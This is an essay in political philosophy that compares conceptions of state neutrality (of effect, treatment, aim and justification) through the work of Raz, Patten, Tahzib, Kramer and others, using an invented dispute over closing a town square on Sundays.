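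The worry that neutrality of effect is redundant once a fair baseline has been chosen seems overstated. A surveyor must choose a sea level before measuring a hill's height, but the measurement is still useful. Similarly, a council that has settled on a fair baseline can still learn which policies depart from it, in whose favour and by how much.

It cannot use neutrality of effect to settle a dispute about what is fair. Residents who disagree about justice will choose different baselines, so they will disagree about which policy has equal effects. Taken literally, Raz's last premise would require that nobody ever has better grounds for one view of a fair starting point than for another, which is a much stronger claim than his examples support. The argument does succeed against people who hoped that equal effects could be a standard independent of such views.

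### A conflict over the whole of life

Raz's demand that a state be comprehensively neutral about the good life leads to a different objection. Under narrow neutrality, a country can keep selling food to one side in a war as long as it withholds weapons from both. In a conflict over how to live, no kind of help is separate from the conflict in the way food is, because anything that helps a person live well is part of what the conflict is about. A state that was even-handed only about a few special resources would therefore miss most of what matters. To be neutral, it would have to equalize its help and hindrance in everything it does, from school hours to the price of electricity, which no state can do.

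Sadurski rightly complains that Raz never explains this final step, the claim that liberal states are incapable of comprehensive neutrality. One can fill the gap with Rawls's premises about effects that nobody can cancel or measure, and these premises become more plausible as the number of effects grows. But the objection then depends on Rawls's argument and shares its limits.

Sadurski also denies that neutrality has to be comprehensive. He says that conceptions of the good usually need some specific resources and protections, while others are more or less irrelevant to their rivalry. People who disagree about banning obscene literature will also disagree about which policy would be neutral, but they can all see that the dispute is about that law. Sadurski also gives the example of a man who cannot become a priest because the state is militantly atheist. Better sports facilities or more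 foreign travel would hardly make up for this. To be neutral towards him, the state must consider what a priestly vocation requires, but it need not consider his opportunities for sport or travel.

The example supports Sadurski but creates a difficulty for neutrality of effect. If sport cannot make up for a lost vocation, the offsetting policies that Patten's definition calls for must come from the same part of life as the loss, and sometimes no such policy exists. The square is either quiet at noon on a given Sunday or it isn't, and lower shop rents do not give the keepers their quiet. Dividing the conflict into separate pieces gives the state less to measure but also fewer ways to compensate.

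Iwasa objects that Sadurski never shows how the state could be even narrowly neutral in the priest's case. If the state gives the man some chance to become a priest, it disappoints atheistic communitarians, who favour a way of life incompatible with religious freedom. It cannot realize one of these ideals without sacrificing the other. The objection succeeds only if the state has to be neutral towards both. Patten holds that the state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination, and most defenders of neutrality set a similar limit.

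A milder version of the objection still holds under the limit. The keepers want the town to share a day of rest, not to outlaw trade. This is partly a wish about how other people spend their Sundays, though few would call it unjust. Raz explicitly counts ideals of the good society among conceptions of the good. Where people hold such ideals, a dispute over one square can involve only local resources and still be about what sort of town it is. Sadurski therefore seems right about many conflicts, but not about some of those that people care about most.

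### Three citizens and one quantity

Iwasa thinks Raz's example of a war with only two sides makes neutrality look easier than it is. He imagines that people want different amounts of a single good, and that too much of it is as unwelcome as too little. One citizen wants −4 units and another wants 6. The state can be neutral between them by supplying 1 unit, which is 5 units from what each wants. Now suppose a third citizen wants 1 unit. If the state still supplies 1, she gets what she wants while the other two are each 5 units away from what they want. No other quantity would be neutral either, because only 1 is equally far from −4 and 6.

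Iwasa says that with many citizens, the possibility of a neutral value is almost zero. If three people want three different amounts on a single scale, it is exactly zero, because no point on a line is equally far from three others. He grants that the state could get nearer to neutrality, mathematically speaking, by supplying an amount far from what anyone wants, such as 1,000 units. The three citizens would then be 1,004, 994 and 999 units from their wishes, which are nearly equal distances in proportion. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served citizens would have grown from 5 units to 10, so the state would be less neutral when measured by differences instead of ratios.

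The larger problem is that equal distance is not equal effect. Distance measures how far a person is from what she wants, while Raz's definition concerns help and hindrance, which are changes in her situation. Suppose the state has been supplying 10 units and cuts the supply to 7. The three citizens were 14, 4 and 9 units from their wishes and are now 11, 1 and 6. Each is 3 units better off, so the effect is equal, although no two of them are equally satisfied.

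A state can also end up satisfying two citizens equally by affecting them unequally. If it moves from 0 units to 1, it reaches the point that was neutral between the first two citizens, but it makes one of them a unit worse off and the other a unit better off. So the example proves that a state can't satisfy these three people equally, but not that it can't affect them equally.

Even equal satisfaction is sometimes possible when a good can be shared over time. Suppose the city alternates between holding the market one Sunday and closing the square the next. Each trader's average rating is then 5 (the mean of 8 and 2), as is each keeper's (0 and 10) and each musician's (4 and 6). The three groups are equally satisfied despite their different wishes, even though the schedule includes no concerts. The total is 500 points, compared with 560 under permanent closure. If the square used to hold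 a market every week, the new schedule still affects the residents unequally, because each trader loses 3 points while each keeper gains 5 and each musician gains 1.

Iwasa also argues, independently of the geometry, that if a conception of the good cannot be measured, the state cannot know what would be neutral with respect to it. The calculations about the square assume that a trader's 5 and a keeper's 5 stand for the same amount of satisfaction, which a rating form does not guarantee. This problem supports Rawls's doubt about measurement and applies to both realizability and popularity.

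### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Most of these arguments target perfect equality. Tahzib grants that strict equality of outcome is an impossibly strong demand but doesn't see this as a reason to stop caring about effects. He treats neutrality as a matter of degree. A government that funds one church is further from neutrality than one that funds all the main ones, and we can see this without knowing how to achieve exact balance.

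This is a good reply to Rawls where rough offsets are possible, and to Iwasa's example. It is an incomplete reply to the baseline argument, because "closer to neutral" also needs a baseline. Still, two policies may rank the same way from most of the baselines anyone would propose. We can measure how unequally a policy affects the groups by the gap between the most and least favourable changes. By that measure, alternating Sundays are more neutral than permanent closure from three of the four baselines above (a weekly market, a weekly concert and the rotation), but not from the one where the square is already closed. A council could reasonably give this agreement some weight, even though it is not a proof.

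Raz's view on whether neutrality can be approximated is less certain than some accounts suggest. According to Iwasa, Raz argues that we can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) describes him as rejecting neutrality as neither possible nor desirable, which leaves open whether it can be approximated. The passages Iwasa quotes from Raz's fifth chapter do not explicitly deny that it can. The baseline argument would rule out approximation if all its premises were true, because without a baseline nobody could say which of two policies came closer to neutrality. The argument about comprehensive conflict would not rule it out, because a state could be even-handed in more or fewer areas of life. The claim that neutrality cannot even be approximated is therefore safer to treat as Iwasa's interpretation.

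### Impossible, indeterminate or unwanted

Only Rawls's argument comes close to showing that neutrality of effect is impossible, and it shows this as a practical matter. The argument is most convincing about how many people will hold each conception of the good in the long run. Raz's argument from comprehensive conflict reaches the same conclusion only by relying on Rawls's premises. Iwasa's example shows that equal satisfaction, rather than neutrality of effect, is strictly impossible.

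The baseline argument, best illustrated by Uruguay, shows that equal effect is indeterminate until somebody specifies a starting point, and that the choice of starting point will usually rest on a view about fairness. Kymlicka's and Arneson's arguments about liberties and fair shares show that there are things liberals should not sacrifice for equal effects, but they have no force against someone who isn't a liberal.

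A public body that promised equal effects would therefore have to state its baseline, say whether it meant effects on popularity or on realizability, and set the period over which it would measure them, so that others could check whether it had kept the promise.

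## Equal opportunity and equal treatment as substitutes for equal effects

Rawls gave up neutrality of effect with some unease. Tahzib points to a footnote where Rawls concedes that this may lead to an excessively secular public life. Rawls also says that teaching children about liberal citizenship may in practice bring them up as liberals in everything, and that we may have to accept such effects, "often with regret". Tahzib asks whether a state that regrets these effects should at least try to reduce or compensate for them. Several philosophers have looked for a requirement, mainly equal opportunity or equal treatment, that would keep some of this concern without demanding equal effects.

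Simon Clarke, one of the few who still defend a form of consequential neutrality, wants to equalise opportunities. In the formula that Tahzib quotes, state action must not have the effect of "giving some people greater opportunities to pursue their ideals" than other people have. This still restricts the effects of state action, but only its effects on opportunity. If a city lets musicians play in the square and nobody comes to listen, the musicians have had their opportunity, so they have no complaint about neutrality unless the city does something like banning their amplifiers while letting market traders use loudspeakers.

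Clarke's requirement allows two readings of equal opportunity. If it means an equal chance of success, the city owes the opera lover a large subsidy because her plans are expensive, and the requirement becomes neutrality of effect measured by realizability. If it means equal freedom and equal resources, the city owes her nothing extra. Liberals who hold people responsible for expensive aims can accept only the second reading, which makes the requirement mostly about what the state provides.

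### Equalising what the state puts in

Patten describes lawmaking as a state, with certain intentions, adopting a policy that one can expect to have certain effects. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification concern the intentions, neutrality of effect concerns the effects, and Patten's neutrality of treatment concerns the policy itself. A state breaches neutrality of treatment when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. A policy accommodates a conception if one can expect the policy, together with whatever else people need, to make that conception more successful.

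Patten argues that neutrality of treatment is distinct from neutrality of effect, even though this definition mentions success, because we can often measure what somebody puts in without looking at what comes out. He imagines a philanthropist dividing money between two worthy projects. Suppose she has £100,000, and a theatre would need £70,000 to do as well as a community garden could do with £30,000. Giving the theatre £70,000 and the garden £30,000 would equalise results, while giving each £50,000 would equalise inputs. The two rules lead to different gifts, even though money counts as an input only because of what it can achieve.

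Patten's tax example shows that a state can treat people unequally even when nobody changes their way of life as a result. The state taxes the goods used in one conception of the good at 15% and those used in a rival conception at 25%, so followers of the rival conception pay £10 more in tax on every £100 they spend. The state treats them worse even if it has no wish to discourage them and no opinion about how they live, and even if their way of life loses no adherents. Similarly, an aggregator that gave one group's ratings a weight of 0.6 would treat that group worse, even in a vote where the same option would have won without the weighting.

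The opposite happens in Patten's example of a public field. A local authority that used to forbid team sports there now lets any group sign up for the sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so softball becomes much easier to play while the cricketers still can't get a proper game together. The effects are very unequal, even when measured by realizability. But Patten regards the policy as neutral because the authority has given both groups the same rights, and most people would probably agree that it has not taken sides.

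Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, doubts that Patten has moved beyond effects. Lister reads the field example as counting only direct effects, with background conditions such as the number of players held fixed. The authority removed the same obstacle for both sports and is not responsible for the shortage of cricketers. This seems right, and it makes neutrality of treatment less of a departure from neutrality of effect than Patten suggests. The idea is just as useful, though, because a council can compare two groups' rights and tax rates without predicting how many people will take up cricket.

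### Three strategies for the square

Patten describes three strategies for treating conceptions of the good equally:

- **Privatisation:** the state makes general rules that apply to everyone and otherwise neither helps nor hinders the activities people value. Patten's examples include basic liberties, the separation of church and state, and the market.
- **Generic entanglement:** the state provides things that people need whatever they believe. A fire service that protects a synagogue helps its congregation, but it protects every other building too. Schools and hospitals are less pure examples, because only a core of what they offer is useful to almost everyone.
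- **Evenhandedness:** the state gives specific help to one way of life and comparable help to its rivals. A town that builds a skateboard park might also provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts.

Patten considers privatisation the purest strategy but thinks a state will sometimes have good reason to choose another. The city could privatise the square by renting it to the highest bidder each Sunday. This would probably favour the traders, because they would earn money from using the square and the people who want silence would not. Generic entanglement would cover the paving and the street lights, but it cannot settle who uses the square at noon.

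That leaves evenhandedness, and the council then has to decide what it is sharing out equally. It could give each use one Sunday in three. It could also share the Sundays in proportion to the number of residents in each group, which over 20 weeks would mean nine markets, seven days of rest and four concerts. The ratings from the invented vote give these averages:

| Schedule | What it equalises | Each trader | Each keeper | Each musician |
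|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Sunday in three for each use | Sundays per way of life | 4.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Nine markets, seven rest days, four concerts | Sundays per resident | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Market and rest alternate | Average satisfaction | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Alternating between the market and rest satisfies everyone equally but never gives the musicians a concert, so Patten would presumably regard it as unequal treatment. His preference among the other schedules is less clear, because he gives no general measure of accommodation. His field example suggests that each person should have the same rights, while his sports facilities example suggests that each way of life should get something comparable. The keepers do slightly better on one of these measures and the traders on the other.

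Equal amounts can be unfair even when it is obvious what to measure. In Lister's variation on the example, the philanthropist chooses between two elementary schools that want money for extracurricular activities. Parents at the school in a wealthy neighbourhood could easily raise the money themselves, while those at the school in a poor neighbourhood would struggle to raise any. Giving both schools the same sum may not show them equal concern. Lister concludes that we presumably need a theory of justice to work out which equalities matter. Patten's clearest examples assume that people already have fair shares of resources, but these parents don't.

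### Fair opportunity for self-determination

Patten derives neutrality from a more basic principle, that people should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means the ability to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good they actually hold. He observes that the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. In the same way, a state can have a reason to be neutral that is not itself neutral. Larmore, by contrast, wants a neutral defence of neutrality.

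Patten's main examples involve lacrosse. Suppose a town uses general tax revenue to build an expensive lacrosse facility and plans nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care for lacrosse are paying for other people's sport. The fact that anyone may take up the game doesn't help them, because they have lost money they needed for their current aims. Patten draws here on Rawls, who thought that, once the distribution of income is just, citizens should pay for optional public goods in proportion to how much they benefit.

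Rawls's principle does not explain every case. The town could instead impose a special tax on lacrosse and spend the proceeds on schools. Schools are not optional, so the lacrosse players are not paying for somebody else's hobby. The tax still seems unfair because it makes them carry more of a common burden than other residents merely for enjoying lacrosse. Patten concludes that the deeper problem in both examples is the loss of a fair opportunity for self-determination.

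He extends the argument to perfectionist policies, even those based on correct judgements about which lives are better. Some people will respond to the state's encouragement and benefit from it. Others will carry on as before but still pay for the policy, and their way of life may become more expensive and less rewarding as people leave it. By the state's own account, these people were already badly off, and the policy has made them worse off.

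Other considerations can outweigh this reason for neutrality. Its strength depends on how much a policy reduces people's fair opportunity, how important the competing goal is, and whether the state could achieve that goal another way. Patten accepts that a modest subsidy might be defensible if it saved opera from disappearing and cost each taxpayer very little, although it would still be slightly unfair. More is at stake when a policy affects religion, sexuality, family or art. People often feel unable to compromise on these commitments, and a refusal to accommodate them can suggest that someone is not a full member of the community. Patten's example is a state that lets opposite-sex couples marry but not same-sex couples.

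Some conceptions of the good have no claim to neutral treatment. Someone whose ideal requires him to control other people would be asking the state to respect his fair opportunity for self-determination by denying them theirs, which Patten considers contradictory. Patten also excludes conceptions so worthless that people are better off failing to live by them, even if they find nothing better, and acknowledges that this is a small concession to perfectionism.

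An opponent could accept all this and still ask why a fair opportunity should require equal inputs. Patten concedes that someone who stands by while a bully attacks a weaker person is hardly neutral. He replies that nobody expects the local authority to make cricket as successful as softball, and that people with a fair share should take responsibility for aims that are unpopular or costly. But he grants that these points don't settle the matter. Neutrality of treatment depends on the view that justice concerns people's resources. Those who think justice also concerns how well people's lives go will want the state to pay some attention to effects.

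### Languages and churches

Equal treatment isn't always possible. Kymlicka's argument for minority rights, as Lister explains it, relies partly on the fact that a state can do without an official church but not without a language. Courts and parliaments have to work in fairly few languages, and a state can recognise only some holidays.

None of Patten's strategies fully solves the problem. The state cannot privatise the language of its own courts, and no single language serves everyone the way a fire service does. The state can be evenhanded by using two or three languages, but a country with forty could hardly hold trials and debate laws in all of them. Lister attributes this limit to human cognition, technology and resources. Better translation software would probably raise the number of languages a state can manage, but somebody would still have to decide which version of a law prevails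 when translations differ.

The choice of an official language puts some people at a disadvantage even though their way of life is compatible with justice. Lister thinks the state may therefore owe them some compensation or accommodation in other areas of policy. This could make its decisions more neutral taken together, though not individually. In the dispute over the square, the council might give employees whose holy day is Friday or Saturday the right to take that day off instead of Sunday.

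Critics objected that the original argument assumed neutrality of effect. Patten's account largely avoids this objection because the complaint is about what the state provides, namely public business in one language and not in another. Compensation is harder to decide. Interpreters and minority-language schools are different kinds of input from an official language, and there is no obvious way to work out how many lessons would make up for being unable to address parliament. Officials would have to look at how people fare, for example whether they can follow their own trials or get a public job. These are still effects, although they are much easier to observe than the future popularity of a religion.

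The language argument also bears on whether a fair baseline makes neutrality redundant. According to Lister, Patten's later book, *Equal Recognition* (2014), measures equal accommodation from a baseline of fair opportunity for self-determination, the same value on which Patten grounds neutrality. Lister argues that we can't replace neutrality by asking only what that value requires, because the baseline can itself be non-neutral. Justice requires political liberties, which people exercise by speaking and writing, but it doesn't generally require them to use one official language. Even a state with just institutions can therefore favour some cultures through the form those institutions take.

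### Crucifixes and Christmas trees

Other acts of favouritism are easy to avoid but hard to describe as a loss of opportunity. Tahzib reports several examples from Chiara Cordelli, a critic of Patten. Crucifixes hang in Italian courtrooms, many Western governments sponsor Christmas trees and nativity scenes, and a chaplain paid by taxpayers opens each session of the US Senate with a prayer. A state normally reduces someone's opportunity for self-determination by taking away her freedom, her resources or the capabilities she needs. A courtroom crucifix takes none of these from a Muslim defendant, but it still looks like a departure from neutrality.

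In a 2017 reply to critics, Patten accepted that fair opportunity for self-determination needs support from other values, and mentioned "fair access to the state's symbolic resources". On the amended view, even a purely symbolic establishment of religion reduces people's opportunities.

Tahzib thinks this makes the requirement far too strict. If a publicly funded Christmas tree reduces someone's opportunity to live a non-Christian life, he argues, then an advertisement for joining Britain's National Health Service reduces her opportunity to have a career outside medicine. He accepts that the state can reduce people's opportunities by systematically stigmatising them. But if a nativity scene is enough to do this, it is unclear which policies could count as neutral.

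The advertisement is not a very good comparison, because a health service is useful to people with almost any conception of the good. Recruiting for it is therefore part of generic entanglement, and nobody takes the advertisement to mean that accountants are lesser citizens. But Tahzib's general point is stronger than his example. States name streets after particular heroes and choose national symbols, and every such choice recognises some people's traditions more than others'. If these are all breaches, the amended view counts almost no policy as neutral, which is the fault Patten found in neutrality of effect.

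Patten could reply that a minor breach needs only a minor justification. A Christmas tree would then matter very little, while a courtroom crucifix would matter more because the defendant can't avoid it and the court has power over him. The reply is sensible, but it requires us to judge how far a policy departs from neutrality, not only whether it does.

### Neutrality by degrees

Tahzib's pluralist account relies on such judgements. He is a perfectionist and does not endorse neutrality as an ideal, but he wants to describe it in its most plausible form. He first considers a threshold version, in which a state is neutral if its justifications and aims are neutral and its actions do not make it exceedingly difficult for anyone to live by a reasonable conception of the good. But people have so many conceptions, some highly eccentric, that any state will probably make at least one exceedingly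 difficult to pursue. If the threshold is "virtually impossible" instead, a state can seriously damage a way of life and still count as neutral.

Tahzib therefore removes the threshold. On his final account, a state is neutral to the extent that it justifies its policies without relying on a controversial conception of the good, does not aim to promote such a conception, and does not in fact advantage some reasonable conceptions over others. Courtroom crucifixes can then make a state less neutral even if they don't deprive anyone of a fair opportunity. He leaves open how to measure advantage, but is sceptical of measuring it purely by people's welfare, partly because the state might then have to subsidise expensive tastes.

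To see whether this account can decide cases, suppose the council is considering three ways of closing the square. It could close it because rest is holy, in order to spread the custom, and give the traders a good site elsewhere. It could close it only to reduce noise, with or without giving them another site. The scores below are invented, and 10 is the most neutral:

| Closure | Justification | Aim | Effect |
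|---|---|---|---|
| For piety, with a new site | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| For quiet, without a new site | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| For quiet, with a new site | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Closing the square for quiet and providing a new site is at least as neutral as each alternative on every dimension, so it comes first whatever weights the council uses. If the councillors who want quiet refuse to pay for a new site, only the other two closures remain, and their order depends on the weights. With equal weights, the closure for quiet without a new site averages 7 and the pious closure averages 4. The pious closure comes first if effects receive more than about 58% of the weight and the other two dimensions share the rest equally.

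Tahzib does not say how much weight each dimension of neutrality should get. He allows that there may be no general answer, since a dimension's importance could vary from case to case. He suggests that asking why neutrality is valuable could help. Lister, for instance, bases it on civic friendship and compares citizens to a married couple who set aside disputed reasons so that they can act together. Tahzib replies that the couple would hardly be acting together if every decision happened to favour the husband, or if the wife recommended a religious school for its good teaching while secretly hoping that it would make their child religious.

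The marriage example gives us a reason to care about effects and aims as well as justifications, but it does not show how much each matters. Residents who all value civic friendship could still disagree about whether a closure with a pious aim harms it more than one that leaves a trader uncompensated. A council that had to choose between those two closures would have to decide how much weight to give aims and effects, and explain its reasons to the residents.

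## Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification

Neutrality of aim limits what a council may try to achieve when it closes the square, and neutrality of justification limits its reasons for pursuing that aim. Officials often meet or breach both at once, because people who try to spread a religion tend to think well of it. Two cases about religion show that officials can still meet one requirement while breaching the other.

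### A church for the sake of peace, and freedom for the sake of God

Suppose that after years of fighting between sects, a government makes the country's largest church the official one, pays its clergy and puts them in charge of state ceremonies. The officials behind the plan have no opinion about whether the church's doctrines are true. They want more people to join because they expect that people who worship together will stop killing one another. Their justification, civil peace, is neutral, but their aim is partial because the plan depends on one church gaining members at the expense of the others.

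The aim is only arguably partial, because establishing a church could bring peace without converting anyone. In Patten's version of the case, legislators expect many citizens to see a state associated with the majority religion as having more authority. Patten counts both the aim and the justification as neutral, since the legislators want only the social benefits. That seems right if the plan could succeed without converts. If it needs them, anyone who wants the peace it would bring must also want the church to grow, at least as a means to that peace.

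The reason given for a policy must also be checked for neutrality. Arneson notes that the example works only if civil peace is uncontroversially good for everyone in the society. A sect that found the meaning of life in holy war would deny this. Most liberals would answer that such an ideal conflicts with justice and has no claim to neutral treatment. They couldn't say the same if the government had established the church to make the country richer, because a person can reject wealth as a goal without wronging anybody.

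Suppose another government protects people of every faith and of none equally because it believes that God wants worship to be free. Its aim is neutral because it is not trying to help any religion, including its own. But it justifies the policy with a religious doctrine about which kind of worship has value, so the justification is not neutral. An atheist in this country has the same rights as her neighbours, but the official reason for them depends on a God she does not believe in. Patten mentions a secular parallel, in which the framers of a constitution protect all speech equally because they think, as Mill did, that this will reveal the truth and maximise utility.

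In *Neutralism, Perfectionism and Respect for Persons*, Schefczyk (2012) allows officials to act on reasons that other citizens reject, as long as everyone agrees that the policy itself is reasonable. He calls this agreement a surface consensus. One official may support compulsory schooling because knowledge is valuable in itself, and another because education gives access to higher pleasures, and neither does anything wrong. By the same reasoning, an atheist may have no complaint when officials protect freedom of worship for religious reasons, because atheists support that freedom for reasons of their own.

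Schefczyk's view fits an individual official better than a government's declared doctrine. If the ministers later concluded that God wants worship to be free but not mocked, they would pass a blasphemy law for the same reason. The surface consensus would then end, so Schefczyk could object to the new law. But the atheist would have had good reason to worry even before that, because she could not have argued with the ministers about her rights without first arguing about God.

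### Reasons given and reasons available

Whether a policy is neutral in its justification depends on which reasons count. Suppose the councillors close the square because they think rest is holy, but tell the public they did it because market workers are tired. The closure also lets patients in a nearby hospital sleep, a reason the councillors could have used but none of them noticed.

Tahzib distinguishes neutrality of publicly stated justification from neutrality of objective justification. The stated version depends on the wording of a law and on what legislators tell one another and the public. The objective version requires only that a good neutral justification exists, even if nobody ever gave it. The closure passes both tests, but it would fail a test based on the council's actual motive, which was piety.

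Stated reasons have the advantage that citizens can find and challenge them. If the council cites tired workers, a trader can ask why it lets the same workers unload lorries at midnight. But the people who vote on a law often give different reasons for it, and as Tahzib points out, it's unclear whether all the reasons have to be neutral or only one of them. Councillors can also pass a test of stated reasons by keeping their non-neutral reasons to themselves.

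If any available neutral reason is enough to justify a policy, almost every policy passes the test, because someone who searches for such a reason after the decision will almost always find one. Any policy large enough to matter has dozens of effects, and nearly everyone values some of them. For example, a subsidy for one church keeps old roofs in repair and gives work to builders, and a ban on evening concerts saves electricity.

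Defenders of the objective version can demand more. Tahzib's formulation requires a good justification, and Patten wants reasons that are "sufficiently plausible and weighty". To use invented numbers, suppose that quiet for the patients counts 30 points in favour of closing the square, the holiness of rest counts another 40 in favour, and the traders' losses count 50 against. Closure comes out 20 points ahead on all three considerations, but 20 points behind if the holiness of rest is excluded. The patients' quiet is a neutral reason for closure, but the neutral considerations together weigh against it, so a demanding test would reject it.

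Even the demanding test ignores what the officials were thinking. Reiff (2022), in *Neutrality and Excellence*, objects that it gives more moral weight to a hypothetical neutral justification than to overwhelming evidence of an actual partial one. Neutrality then becomes "a technical, almost bureaucratic requirement". Reiff contrasts this with Rawls's method of working out principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they were unbiased. That method helps to remove bias from our judgements, whereas imagining a justification for a decision already taken helps to hide bias.

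Reiff's example is the law against murder. Its defenders can say that murder stops victims from pursuing their conceptions of the good, but he thinks the law is really driven by condemnation of the murderer's conception. The example is not very convincing, since concern for victims is surely a large part of why people want the law. In any case, the state doesn't have to be neutral about what people owe one another, and Reiff holds that neutrality plays no part in deciding which rights people have. His objection has more force in a dispute about the square, because traders who have heard councillors call commerce degrading will not be reassured that someone could have cited the hospital instead.

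Reiff also reports a warning from the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer that even an actual neutral reason, such as civil order, could lead a state to segregate or expel a minority whose presence provokes violence. Reiff adds that there would be more such cases if merely hypothetical reasons were enough. The warning is sound, but expelling a minority is wrong mainly because it is gravely unjust, and neutral reasons were never supposed to guarantee that a policy is just.

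Available reasons do matter when a new council inherits the closure and has to decide whether to keep it. It would be odd to reopen the square and wake the patients just because the earlier councillors acted out of piety. So the reasons now available are a better guide to what should happen next, though the reasons that moved officials seem the better guide to whether they wronged anyone.

### Convivia

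In Kramer's imaginary state of Convivia, the government makes Buddhism the national religion and gives it special privileges. If it did so because it considered Buddhism true or superior, it would plainly breach neutrality of justification. But suppose, as Tahzib does in retelling the case, that the government instead argues that the spread of Buddhism will increase domestic peace and public-spiritedness. Suppose also that it is right, and that these benefits outweigh every neutral consideration against the policy.

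Convivia then satisfies the demanding version of objective justification. If the government is also sincere, Convivia satisfies every other reading of the requirement too. Yet establishing a religion plainly departs from neutrality. Tahzib concludes that neutrality of justification is too weak because it permits intuitively partial arrangements. Raz, Arneson, Patten and Clarke have made similar arguments, and Patten's neutrality of treatment is partly a response to them.

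Real states build nations by milder means, such as setting a school curriculum or renaming rivers after heroes. Tahzib observes that they often do so for neutral reasons, such as social cohesion, but still promote one common culture. Kymlicka, whom he quotes, calls this culture "far from trivial" and notes that people have seriously resisted attempts to integrate them into it.

A defender of neutrality of justification could deny that Convivia is partial. A reviewer of Tahzib's paper suggested this with the story of Alf, who is locked in a room with a banana and a pear. Alf badly needs potassium, so he eats the banana. The reviewer argued that Alf has shown a preference for potassium, but not for bananas over pears. In the same way, Convivia prefers public spirit and has chosen Buddhism only as an effective way of getting it.

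Tahzib replies that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. It counts something as a preference for Buddhism only if the state favours Buddhism for its own sake, which is already the test for neutrality of justification. In one sense Alf obviously prefers the banana, even if only for its potassium. Tahzib takes this to support the view that neutrality has several dimensions, since Convivia is partial in its effects but neutral in its justification. The comparison also leaves out why we care about the case. Unlike the pear, Convivia's Christians and atheists can be wronged, since they have to live under a government that has given official privileges to somebody else's religion.

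### Neutral means as well as neutral ends

Kramer, who defends neutrality of aim, thinks it can deal with Convivia. He argues that a state's means must be neutral as well as its end. Public spirit is a neutral end, but Convivia has deliberately raised one religion above the others to achieve it. Likewise, he says that a law making schoolchildren recite prayers to promote social stability is "non-neutrally intended to favor religious conceptions of the good", even if the legislators think none of those conceptions true.

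Tahzib asks what makes the means partial. Kramer might be reasoning that legislators intend the prayers, that the prayers will help religion, and that the legislators therefore intend to help religion. This argument fails because people do not intend every effect of their intentional actions. Suppose the prayers calm the country but put a generation of children off religion. The legislators may be surprised, but they have not failed at anything they were trying to do.

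Kramer might instead mean that prescribing prayers is itself favouring religion, whatever the prayers cause. In that case, no one could intend to prescribe the prayers without intending to favour religion. Tahzib rejects this too. If he intends to thank three people, he will necessarily thank a prime number of people, but he need not intend to thank a prime number. Both descriptions fit the act, but he may have only one in mind. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, which comes from debates about double effect, the doctrine that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing harm one merely foresees.

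Tahzib is right that a person can intend a means without intending its effects. But this does not show that Convivia, at least as he describes it, is neutral in aim. The government expects peace and public spirit to come from the spread of the Buddhist creed, so if the creed did not spread, the plan would have failed at an intermediate step. The government therefore aims at Buddhism's success much as someone who takes a train to a meeting aims to catch the train. The school prayers are different, because reciting the same words every morning might calm a country even if every child remained an atheist.

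Once neutrality of aim covers means, it therefore condemns Convivia, but it does not condemn Patten's version of establishment, which works without converts. To condemn that version too, Kramer would have to say that giving privileges to one religion is partial in itself, however many members that religion gains or loses. This seems true, and the example of the prime number does little to refute it. Tahzib can thank three people without thinking about primes, whereas legislators who reserve privileges for Buddhism have to decide that the other religions will go without them. But an aim of this kind concerns how the state treats religions rather than how well they do, so Kramer's requirement would then come very close to neutrality of treatment.

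### Dead legislators

Some critics also object to neutrality of aim because a state may not be able to have intentions. The members of a council, for example, can want different things from the same vote. George Sher, a perfectionist whose *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) is one of the main attacks on state neutrality, adds that even if we could construct a state's intentions from those of its members, it would be strange for a law's legitimacy to depend on them. In a passage Tahzib quotes, he asks how the "mental processes of long-dead persons" could determine whether an old and settled law is legitimate.

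Sher also argues that neutrality of aim has the absurd consequence that, if a good law was passed with non-neutral intentions, officials would apparently have to repeal it and pass it again with neutral ones.

Kramer answers that interpreting a law is "not an exercise in mind-reading". Courts and legal scholars regularly attribute purposes to laws without claiming to know what anyone privately thought. They ask which objectives would best explain why officials adopted the law and have kept it. Their evidence includes the law's terms, the responsible officials' public statements about it, and the social setting of those statements.

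Suppose a bylaw of 1890 closes the square on Sundays, and the councillors who passed it spoke at length about the fourth commandment. The present council keeps it because the market staff want a shared day off. On Kramer's approach, the bylaw's aim can change without a new vote, because the people who sustain a law count as well as those who enacted it. But if the bylaw bans silent games of chess and allows an hour of church bells, it would be hard to explain as a way to give staff a day off or keep the square quiet, whatever the council now says.

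This differs from asking what could justify the bylaw. A benefit nobody had thought of might justify the bylaw but could not explain why the council adopted or kept it. Kramer's method therefore avoids the main fault of available reasons, while relying on evidence that citizens can check.

Tahzib accepts the reply but lists its difficulties. Interpreters have to judge whether officials were sincere and which of several plausible aims was the main one. Kramer concedes that some laws may have no identifiable aim. It is unclear whether such a law satisfies neutrality of aim or whether the requirement doesn't apply to it. The same doubt could arise about a preference filter that a computer has learned from examples.

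Kramer's method, which reads a law's aim from its text and setting, also bears on the dispute about school prayers. Tahzib's case of thanking three people depends on what one person has in mind. On Kramer's method, we ask whether favouring religion is part of the best explanation of the law, even if no legislator consciously thought about it. In a country where several secular rituals would have calmed the schools equally well, the choice of prayer suggests that favouring religion is part of the explanation. Where only prayer would have worked, stability may be the whole explanation, and Tahzib's objection stands.

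### Why a reason should matter to the person who pays

A trader who can no longer work on Sundays loses the same income whether the council closed the square to benefit the patients or to honour God. He could reasonably ask why the councillors' reasons should matter to him.

One common answer is that neutrality prevents conflict. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* describes it as a strategy for social peace that respects human dignity, and warns that a state which uses coercion to help one side invites conflict and oppression. This is plausible as a general rule about divided societies. But in Convivia, establishment brings peace, so an appeal to peace would support the policy that defenders of neutrality most want to rule out. If establishment is still wrong there, the reason must involve dignity or respect.

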